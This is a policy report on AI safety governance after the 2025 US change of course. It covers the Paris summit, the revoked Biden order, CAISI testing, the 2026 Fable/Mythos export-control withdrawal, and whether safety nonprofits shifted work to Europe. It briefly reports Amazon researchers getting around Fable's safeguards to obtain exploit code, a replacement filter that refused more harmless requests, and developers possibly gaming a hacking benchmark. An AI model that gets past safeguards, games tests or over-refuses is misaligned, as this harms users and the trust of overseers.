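# AI safety policy work in allied countries after the US change of course in 2025

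## The Paris summit and the change in US policy

AI safety policy is the effort to get governments to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, such as its use in cyberattacks or biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. Much of this work used to focus on Washington, since most of the companies that build the strongest systems are American. The US government changed course in early 2025. President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI in January, and in February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about safety. Organizations in the field began to pay more attention to the European Union, the United Kingdom and international bodies, and later to Singapore, India and South Korea. People disagree about whether these governments can make up for the missing US federal laws, orders, testing and enforcement,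 since most of the companies they would be trying to govern are mainly subject to US law.

### Developers and policy organizations

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can write, program and answer questions across most subjects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples. The list changes over time because a leading model may be ordinary within a year.

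Money and chips largely explain why most of these companies are American. Developers train their models on huge numbers of specialized processors, in data centers that use enormous amounts of electricity, and American investors have paid for more of this than anyone else. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle to build data centers in the United States, though Elon Musk doubted that the investors had the money, as Al Jazeera's *Paris AI summit* recounted. In *Remarks*, the transcript of his Paris speech, Vance (2025) listed the parts of the industry that the US holds, from chip design to algorithms, and credited an open regulatory environment for the investment behind them. That last claim is hard to test because the US also had the cloud companies, the venture capital and the universities,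 and any of these might account for the investment.

There are exceptions. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London, though Google is American. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised the industry in January 2025 with a model that it said had cost less than $6 million in computing power to train.

AI safety policy organizations are mostly nonprofits, think tanks and university centers. Some of their work is research, such as how a government could tell that a model is dangerous before its release. Much of it is advice, which staff give by commenting on draft laws, briefing legislators and officials, and sitting on expert panels. Other organizations campaign in public. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of larger models for six months. None of these organizations can compel a company to act, so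 they depend on governments that are willing to take their advice, and an election can undo years of their work with a government.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

For about a year and a half they had several such governments. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that attendance was capped at 100 people from 30 countries and that the summit's declaration had 29 signatories. The United States and China both signed.

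Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a safety researcher, described the aims of the meeting in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defense institute. The hosts wanted a more rigorous science of the risks, so they set up the panel behind the International AI Safety Report. They wanted companies to present and improve their methods for keeping models safe. They also hoped that rival states would cooperate on dangers likely to cross borders. Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute around the same time to test models and study what could go wrong with them.

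The Seoul summit followed in May 2024. The panel presented an interim version of its report, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks would lead them to hold a model back. Ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration and agreed to link their institutes, which led to an international network chaired by the United States. All of these commitments were voluntary, and a company that broke its pledge faced only embarrassment. Even so, CSIS found that many of the companies had kept their pledge by the Paris summit.

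### The revoked order

The United States had gone further at home. On October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Under the order, companies developing the most powerful models did not need permission to release them, but they had to report to the Commerce Department. The reports had to describe the training, disclose who owned the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and include the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

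Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). CIO Dive, a trade news site, reported that he called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. Three days later, in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. He told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. He told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, and to grant exemptions until they could do so.

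Biden's executive order was easy to undo because Congress had never put it into law, and a president can revoke any earlier executive order. Trump's orders can be undone the same way. He signed a new one in June 2026, after the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House. Some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

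### Vance's speech

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the third summit, which the French government had renamed the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron wanted it to convey optimism, and he announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The focus had therefore already shifted away from safety when Vance gave his first speech abroad as vice president there on February 11, 2025, and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity."

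Vance made four points. He said American AI would remain the world's standard and the United States would remain the partner other countries choose. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship. Finally, he said the administration would side with workers, and that he expected AI to make them more productive and never replace them.

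The reasoning behind the second point bears on safety policy. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and argued that such a revolution will not happen if rules deter people from taking risks. He also argued that small firms struggle with compliance costs that large ones can bear. He said the loudest demands for regulation very often came from companies that already led the market, and that when such a company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

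Businesses sometimes welcome rules that hurt their rivals more, so the suspicion is reasonable, but it fits some rules better than others. The GDPR, the European privacy law that Vance complained of, applies to small firms as well as large ones. Biden's reporting duty applied only above a very large amount of computing power, according to LegisTrack, a legislation tracker. Most of the startups and graduate students Vance wanted to protect would have used far less.

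He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he had heard some were considering. America, he said, "cannot and will not accept that." He cited two EU laws as examples, the GDPR again and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The warning mattered to anyone who hoped that Europe would regulate frontier developers in Washington's place, because it suggested that Washington might resist such rules as well as declining to write its own.

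Vance said little about the dangers of AI. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and talked instead about power plants and chip factories. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to keep threatening capabilities away from hostile states. Near the end he compared AI to a saber of the Marquis de Lafayette's that he had held the day before, a weapon dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse but not the other Bletchley concern, that a system might escape human control, which Vance neither raised nor disputed. He closed by granting that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window, but focus matters." The speech was about priorities and the burden of regulation, and it provides no evidence about how dangerous the models were.

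### The declaration and the two refusals

About 60 governments and regional bodies, including China, India, Japan and Germany, signed the summit's closing declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The text published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories, while Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives the number as 61 countries.

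The declaration is not binding. Its signatories named six priorities, including wider access to AI and lower environmental costs, and backed a platform for public interest AI and observatories to track AI's effects on energy and jobs. They wrote a few lines on safety and did not mention weapons or loss of control. In those lines they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information.

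The United States gave no official explanation for not signing the declaration, as Al Jazeera noted. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off (the story is also available as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*). CSIS also mentioned the references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary, The Times reported during the summit that the US had stipulated no mention of existential risk (a threat to the survival of humanity), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that report is right, only the first of these conditions was met, since the final text refers to the UN and the environment but not to existential risk. The organizers may well have left existential risk out unprompted, since delegates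 had heard in the opening address that they could dismiss it as science fiction.

When the US refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, it had not yet rejected global AI governance as such. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* dates that rejection to September 2025, when a White House official expressed it at the UN Security Council.

Britain seems to have refused to sign for the opposite reason, as the Law Gazette observed. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported a government spokesperson's complaint that the declaration didn't provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans, and the government pointed to other agreements it had signed in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

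Some observers found the UK government's explanation for its refusal weak. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. A person close to the government suggested to the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive," which is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that it was vague. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, in part because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. This does not prove that the UK acted to please the US, but the official reason does not quite explain the decision.

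Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name matched the government's complaint about national security and suited the mood in Washington. CSIS heard rumors at the summit that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name too. The British government was still interested in the most advanced models. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had said publicly that losing control of such systems "would be catastrophic."

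### Reactions

Safety researchers had expected a change of emphasis in Paris, but Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted in his RUSI piece that he and many colleagues had underestimated how fast political priorities were moving. He recounts that many researchers met in hotels around the city for hastily organized sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks, while discussion of the newly published International AI Safety Report took place in a back room of the summit. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it thought vague and unambitious.

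Companies were divided, or at least said different things in different settings. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity." In *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he was polite to the hosts but asked for more urgency about the risks of AI, the coming economic changes and the need for democracies to keep their lead. Yet CSIS noted that no developer used the main event to present the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. Developers showed new products there instead.

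Many people welcomed the end of the old agenda, but their reasons partly conflicted. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits that had treated AI as inherently a safety issue. The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting European-style precautionary regulation. Three Oxford scholars, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, also thought that earlier summits, especially Bletchley, had focused too much on existential threats, but their *The Paris AI Summit* called the meeting a missed opportunity for global governance. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, were pleased that AI's environmental impact had become a lasting issue in international politics.

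Whether Bletchley had overstated the risks depends largely on how capable one expected the models to become, and how soon. Ó hÉigeartaigh relied on forecasts by the people building them. Amodei had written that AI might surpass all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks as early as 2026, and "almost certainly" by 2030. A skeptic could reply that AI developers had a commercial interest in making such forecasts, a suspicion similar to Vance's of incumbents. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the developers' claims were unproven, but also cited evidence that did not depend on their word, namely the hundreds of billions of dollars going into American data centers and the series of difficult mathematics and programming tests that models had passed in the previous three months.

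A few European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and a return to existing bodies such as those of the UN. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to return the next summit, in India, to the Bletchley agenda. He wanted a separate channel for only the most advanced models, with the British and American institutes at its center and other allies joining later. He wrote in the RUSI commentary that any such cooperation would realistically need American support, and he expected a narrow agenda to make that support easier to get.

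## What the United States gave up and what it took up again

By the autumn of 2026, some critics were accusing the Trump administration of controlling AI too much. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, described a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had drawn up a framework for reviewing new models but had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

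Between January 2025 and December 2026, the US record on AI safety differed across four kinds of government work: imposing binding rules on developers, testing their models, negotiating with other governments about the risks, and telling the public what the government is doing. Retreat here means withdrawing from any of these. The common view that the United States has retreated from AI safety is partly right, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

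### What CAISI still tests

The change of course affected testing least. The Biden administration had placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and told the center to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

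The voluntary testing agreements stayed in place after the name change. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to their major models before and after release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, noted in 2026 that many other leading developers had recently done the same. It saw this as a reason not to legislate, since developers could share any model with new capabilities a few weeks before release and give the government time to respond. The Congressional Research Service was less satisfied with the original agreements, which left out some frontier developers and did not provide for making the results public.

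CAISI also tests safeguards, the measures that stop a public model from helping with an attack, and did so for Anthropic in June 2026. But some of the most sensitive work has gone elsewhere. Under Trump's executive order of the same month, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special attention. The order lists NIST among the agencies to consult but does not mention CAISI.

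### From the Action Plan to the June order

Binding rules fared much worse. Biden's reporting duty was already gone when the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the "AI diffusion" rule, a set of Biden-era export controls on chips and model weights. Two months later the White House released *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the plan as based on the view that AI was a race, mainly against China, and that the government should not interfere in commercial development. The plan still gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. Congress did not replace the revoked order with a general law on frontier models, and the White House disputed the states' freedom to pass their own laws.

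The administration reconsidered after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In late May Trump postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he worried that it could cost America its technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

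The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a review process, including a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners." The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The release to partners may come well before the public release, but news reports, including PBS's, described the 30 days as the month before public release.

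All of this is voluntary. Trump specified in the same section that the order does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could fall short if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the dangers. The order also provided no new funding.

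### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on June 12, Anthropic received a mandatory order from the Commerce Department. It barred foreign nationals from two versions of the same underlying model, which the company had released on June 9. The ban applied to foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Claude Fable 5 had gone to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, had gone to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the number of people with access to Fable 5 in the hundreds of millions.

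Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code for exploiting the flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight could produce the same exploit, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic is an interested party, and the government has not published its own account. The government's worry was reasonable in itself. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on concern that military intelligence services in China or Russia could misuse advanced models, and Anthropic itself ranks Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

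On June 26 the department let a set of US organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, it is unclear what the government gained by keeping Fable offline for nearly three weeks.

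The legal basis was thin. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters are fairly common in the chip trade with China, but that nobody had seen one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, allows it to require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second provision justifies cutting off Canadians.

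There is also some doubt about whether anything had been exported. Fable's users receive answers, not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules, and Mayer Brown cites three of its advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

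Commerce could reply that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, slowly and with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay also considers whether Commerce could have added the models to its public list of controlled items. The category for model weights would have come from the diffusion rule, which the administration had scrapped.

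Anthropic complied and objected in public. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23.

Users abroad lost access that day regardless of the strength of the legal argument. Politicians and other prominent people in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the episode a wake-up call and began to speak of frontier models as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Britons lost the model like everyone else. Americans got Mythos back first, and when the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its international partners.

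OpenAI agreed to a limited release without needing a letter. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, as Conner recounts in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He interprets OpenAI's consent in light of what had just happened to Anthropic, and it is hard to interpret it any other way.

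### Talks with China

In diplomacy, the United States left the multilateral discussion on AI and later opened a bilateral one. It refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025 and rejected global AI governance at the UN that September. It was not holding official talks on AI with China either. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last such talks took place in May 2024.

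Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On September 20, after talks with the Chinese vice premier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in the Associated Press report *Bessent*, added that the Chinese state news agency mentioned AI only in general terms. Later that week, the two presidents agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House account in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). They also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The White House expected a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to "super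 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The channel for reporting incidents is modest, and the allies who met at Bletchley are not party to it. Still, it comes closer to the cooperation between rivals that the Bletchley hosts had wanted than anything Washington had done since Trump's return. Trump continued to resist calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

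### The unpublished framework

The agencies reportedly finished their framework in early August 2026, and the White House declined to release it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a hacking benchmark could help developers game the test or attackers learn from it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts this but suggests a public screen, based on computing power or capability, alongside the classified benchmark, so that developers would at least know whether they faced a review. Without one, neither developers nor members of Congress can tell what makes a model "covered." The Center for American Progress worries more about favoritism. Officials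 could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other, without having to disclose it.

Transparency was also limited under Biden, since companies sent their test results to the Commerce Department and not to the public. But anyone could read the order that required this, and a company could work out in advance whether it was covered. In 2026 the rules themselves became secret. The public learned the wording of the letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

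### Retreat or change of method

People who call this record a retreat can point to reporting by developers, which was once required and is now voluntary. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the June order as a sign that opponents of regulation were still in charge. It also questioned the decision to have the Treasury lead a new clearinghouse for software flaws while the agencies with much of the technical expertise serve as consultants.

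The range of dangers covered has also narrowed. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that was good at designing pathogens or evading human control could still fall below the threshold. Trump signed a memorandum on June 5 requiring AI systems for national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," but it applies only to the government's own purchases. The 30-day window applies when a developer plans to release a model, so it leaves out models used only internally.

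The argument for a change of method starts from what the US government can now do. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, but regrets that the administration did not make the review mandatory. The Center for American Progress calls Biden's requirements small compared with a system in which the president decides who may have a model and when. The think tank opposes this administration and has an interest in finding abuses of power, but it could just as easily have accused Trump of neglect.

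The US government can take a model away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening, so it clearly still has a role, but it is less clear whether it is doing the job that safety advocates wanted. It acted after the release, on a report from another company, without a published threshold or any stated reason that others could check. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system without any rhyme or reason" and the worst version of licensing. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk," so outsiders could not tell whether the motive was safety or punishment. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

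The government's discretion may also be weaker than it looks. Courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system with no plausible basis in statute, according to commentary in Just Security on the June order. So far developers have chosen to cooperate, and the government's power over releases depends partly on that choice.

"Retreat" is therefore a fair description of the loss of public, written duties, but since June 2026 it has been misleading about the government's power over model releases. Allied governments that hope to make up for missing federal action would mainly be supplying the missing rules and openness, while the American government could still cut their citizens off from the models in question.

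Congress could legally require what is now discretionary. Members have introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. These might at least make the framework public. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged strong legislation much more likely after the election, though any bill would still need Trump's signature.

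## Which organizations moved their effort, and how one can tell

An AI safety organization that hires someone in Brussels may be giving up on Washington or just growing. Redirection means moving staff, money or attention from US federal policy to other governments. If many organizations did this after the Paris summit, Congress now hears from fewer people who want a law on frontier models. If they only grew, allied governments gained advisers without Washington losing any.

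Suppose an organization has ten policy staff, six working on Washington and four on Europe. If two of them switch from Washington to Europe, the organization has redirected effort, and the European share of its staff rises from 40% to 60%. If it instead hires four more people for Europe, the share rises to 57%, but the Washington team is unchanged. A rising European share is therefore weak evidence of redirected effort unless the number of people working on Washington also falls.

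An organization can appear to have moved its effort when it has only changed its wording, for example by presenting an old paper on testing standards as a contribution to transatlantic cooperation. Some organizations had also worked on EU law for years before many people outside Brussels noticed, so that work can look like a recent move.

### What would count as evidence

Country-by-country budgets from before and after the summit would show whether most organizations moved their effort, but nonprofits seldom publish them. The next best evidence would be a closed office or smaller team in Washington, along with a new office elsewhere.

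Most of the evidence covers only one side of a move. A grant earmarked for EU policy would show where effort was going, but an organization can spend a general support grant anywhere. An office is stronger evidence if people work in it, since registering an address costs little. Job postings have dates and describe the work, but the employer may be replacing someone who left. Publications reflect choices that researchers made months earlier. Seats on official bodies depend on the selection rules and on who else applied. An organization's own statements are the most direct evidence of a change of plan, but it also wants to impress donors, who might well have asked about its plans after February 2025.

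This test would miss an organization that had meant to hire in Washington but, discouraged by Vance's speech, hired in Brussels instead, because outsiders would see only growth. With that caveat, the evidence does not show that any of the organizations below moved its effort away from Washington between February 2025 and December 2026. Two of them set out to do more there.

### Organizations already working on EU policy

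The Future of Life Institute, which had urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration, was already present in Brussels before November 2025, although a job it was advertising there that month could make it look like a newcomer. The *EU Policy Advocate/Lead*, paid €75,000 to €135,000 a year, would lead its work on enforcing EU law on general-purpose models and support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models.

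But the institute already had an EU team of two in January 2022, Brakel and Uuk, who were looking for a third member. It also publishes a fortnightly newsletter on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers meetings in Brussels in November 2026, so if the schedule was unbroken, the first issue came out in the summer of 2022. The advertisement could mean a bigger team or a replacement. It came just after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, which would have been a reason to hire regardless of what Washington did.

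The institute's work in Washington is at least as old, and the sources cited here do not suggest that the institute left. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists bills from 2021 and 2022, and Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* totals its US lobbying filings at about $450,000 through March 2026. That month, its head of US policy was responding to the White House's proposals for AI legislation, according to the institute's own site.

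Its policy director, Mark Brakel, also took part in a conference on AI safety in Singapore in April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, according to the organizers' profile of him (SCAI, *Mark Brakel*, 2025). This is weak evidence of a new interest in Asia, because it was one conference and his job is to lead the team that advises governments, wherever they are.

The Future Society, a Boston-based nonprofit, has an even longer record in Brussels. It joined the EU's register of lobbyists in September 2018, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a page on a site that republishes the register. In 2023 four of its people spent part of their time on EU policy, equivalent to two full-time posts. Between October 2023 and June 2024 they had five meetings about the AI Act with the staff of senior commissioners. The nonprofit's total budget for 2023 was just under €2 million, including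 €365,000 from the Future of Life Institute.

These figures describe the organization in September 2024, five months before the summit, so Vance cannot have prompted its work in Brussels. There is too little evidence to say that it moved its effort after the summit. Showing that would require a later entry with more posts and some sign that the Boston office had cut back its American work.

An organization's address is weak evidence of where it works. The Future Society listed the same Boston street address in the register for its head office and its EU office, and held four of the five meetings on the AI Act by video or online. Someone who judged by offices would conclude that it had no presence in Europe.

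### Organizations doing more in Washington

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization, planned a larger presence on the ground in Washington rather than a move to the continent. Its *Annual Report 2025*, written at the start of 2026, named the Washington expansion as one of its main themes for the year (GovAI, 2026). GovAI also planned new lines of research and a wider range of training programs.

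GovAI may have hired fewer people than it hoped. But its leaders wrote this plan after watching the new administration for a year, and before the White House began to reconsider its own policy, which it did only after Anthropic announced Mythos that April. Evidently they thought work in Washington was worth the money even while the administration was saying it had little interest in safety.

ControlAI went from London to Washington. It campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, the organization had no contacts among British parliamentarians when it began its outreach to them in December 2024, two months before the summit. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

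ControlAI says it began briefing members of the US Congress and their staff in mid-2025. It advertised a Washington post, *Policy Advisor / Senior Policy Advisor*, as one of its first US hires, with a focus on Republicans in Congress and the national security community. In another advertisement, open until late April 2026, it wrote that it was scaling up its outreach to Congress on the model of its British campaign. ControlAI was therefore building a Washington team from almost nothing while safety organizations were supposedly moving their effort to other countries.

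ControlAI was also expanding in other countries. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026). In the previous two months, the number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany had risen from about 50 to more than 100, with one employee in each country. Miotti wrote that ControlAI would expand significantly in the United States and establish a presence in every other G7 country. These figures are the organization's own, and they count meetings, which are much easier to get than legislation.

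Germany requires lobbyists to register, so there is an official record to compare. According to the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, ControlAI's American arm registered on January 19, 2026, from an address in Washington. ControlAI declared no spending and no staff for lobbying in Germany between February and December 2025, and a lobbyist it commissioned, who has a separate entry, declared no income for 2025. The registration does not by itself show that an American organization was turning to Berlin. Any work ControlAI did in Germany that year was too small or too informal to appear in the declared figures.

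The impact report also gives a reason for working in many countries that is unrelated to Trump. Miotti argues that a ban needs a critical mass of countries that take superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war, and that they could then enforce it with treaties, inspections and sanctions. An organization that accepts this argument would work in London, Berlin and Washington under any president. ControlAI's supporters are also mostly American. *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach* puts its mailing list at more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them British and the rest in the United States.

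### Growth in Europe and elsewhere

The Institute for Law & AI does legal research and advises governments. Its core team grew from 20 to 28 in 2025, and its research fellowship drew 9.5 times as many applications as in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The same year, its director, Christoph Winter, advised the AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose models and testified before the European Parliament.

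Winter's advice is evidence that his organization is paying attention to Europe, and it would also be evidence of redirected effort if he had previously spent that time on Congress. But an organization that grows from 20 people to 28 can have its director spend time on Brussels without taking anyone off American work. To tell whether the organization has moved its effort, one would have to know what the eight new people do.

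The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, took on three fellows in October 2025 from the Talos Network, which places people in European AI policy jobs. It assigned two of them to its work on advanced AI (*Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*, 2025). This is an established European organization training people for European work, which didn't require anyone to leave Washington.

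New people entering the field could still change the balance between Washington and Brussels. If most of them choose Europe because American jobs look hopeless, the American side will slowly weaken even though nobody switches. Figures on where fellows found jobs, covering several years before and after 2025, would help show whether this is happening.

### What the largest funder paid for

A large funder could have moved much of the field by attaching conditions to its money. The obvious candidate is Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

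Its call for projects on AI governance, which closed on January 25, 2026, was open to applicants anywhere in the world. The *Request for Proposals* offered grants that typically run from $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years. It listed international coordination as a subject alongside policy, law and technical work. The only distinction it made by location favored American groups, since grants to charities outside the United States might need extra checks. The call was therefore probably not meant to push grantees out of Washington.

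In 2025, Coefficient Giving granted $11,510,081 over two years to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI standards, the governance of computing power and international governance. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, a third-party copy of the grant record, describes the grant as general support that followed an earlier grant in April 2024. Each year's share is more than twice The Future Society's total budget for 2023.

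The institute had a lot of money after the summit, and its funder let it decide how to spend the grant. Some of its work was already international. It could have used the grant to move to Europe, expand its team in Washington, or both, and the evidence is too thin to tell which.

Funders' total giving doesn't show whether work moved, either. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history, but that figure covers all its causes, not just AI. When total giving grows, a European organization can receive more money without any American one receiving less.

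Even if nonprofits made a determined move to Brussels, they would spend little compared with companies there. The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to a study by two campaign groups covered in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. The top salary that the Future of Life Institute offered for its Brussels post is less than a thousandth of the 2025 figure. The comparison is slightly unfair to the nonprofits, because the industry spent much of that money on issues other than the safety of frontier models.

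### Counting the Scientific Panel

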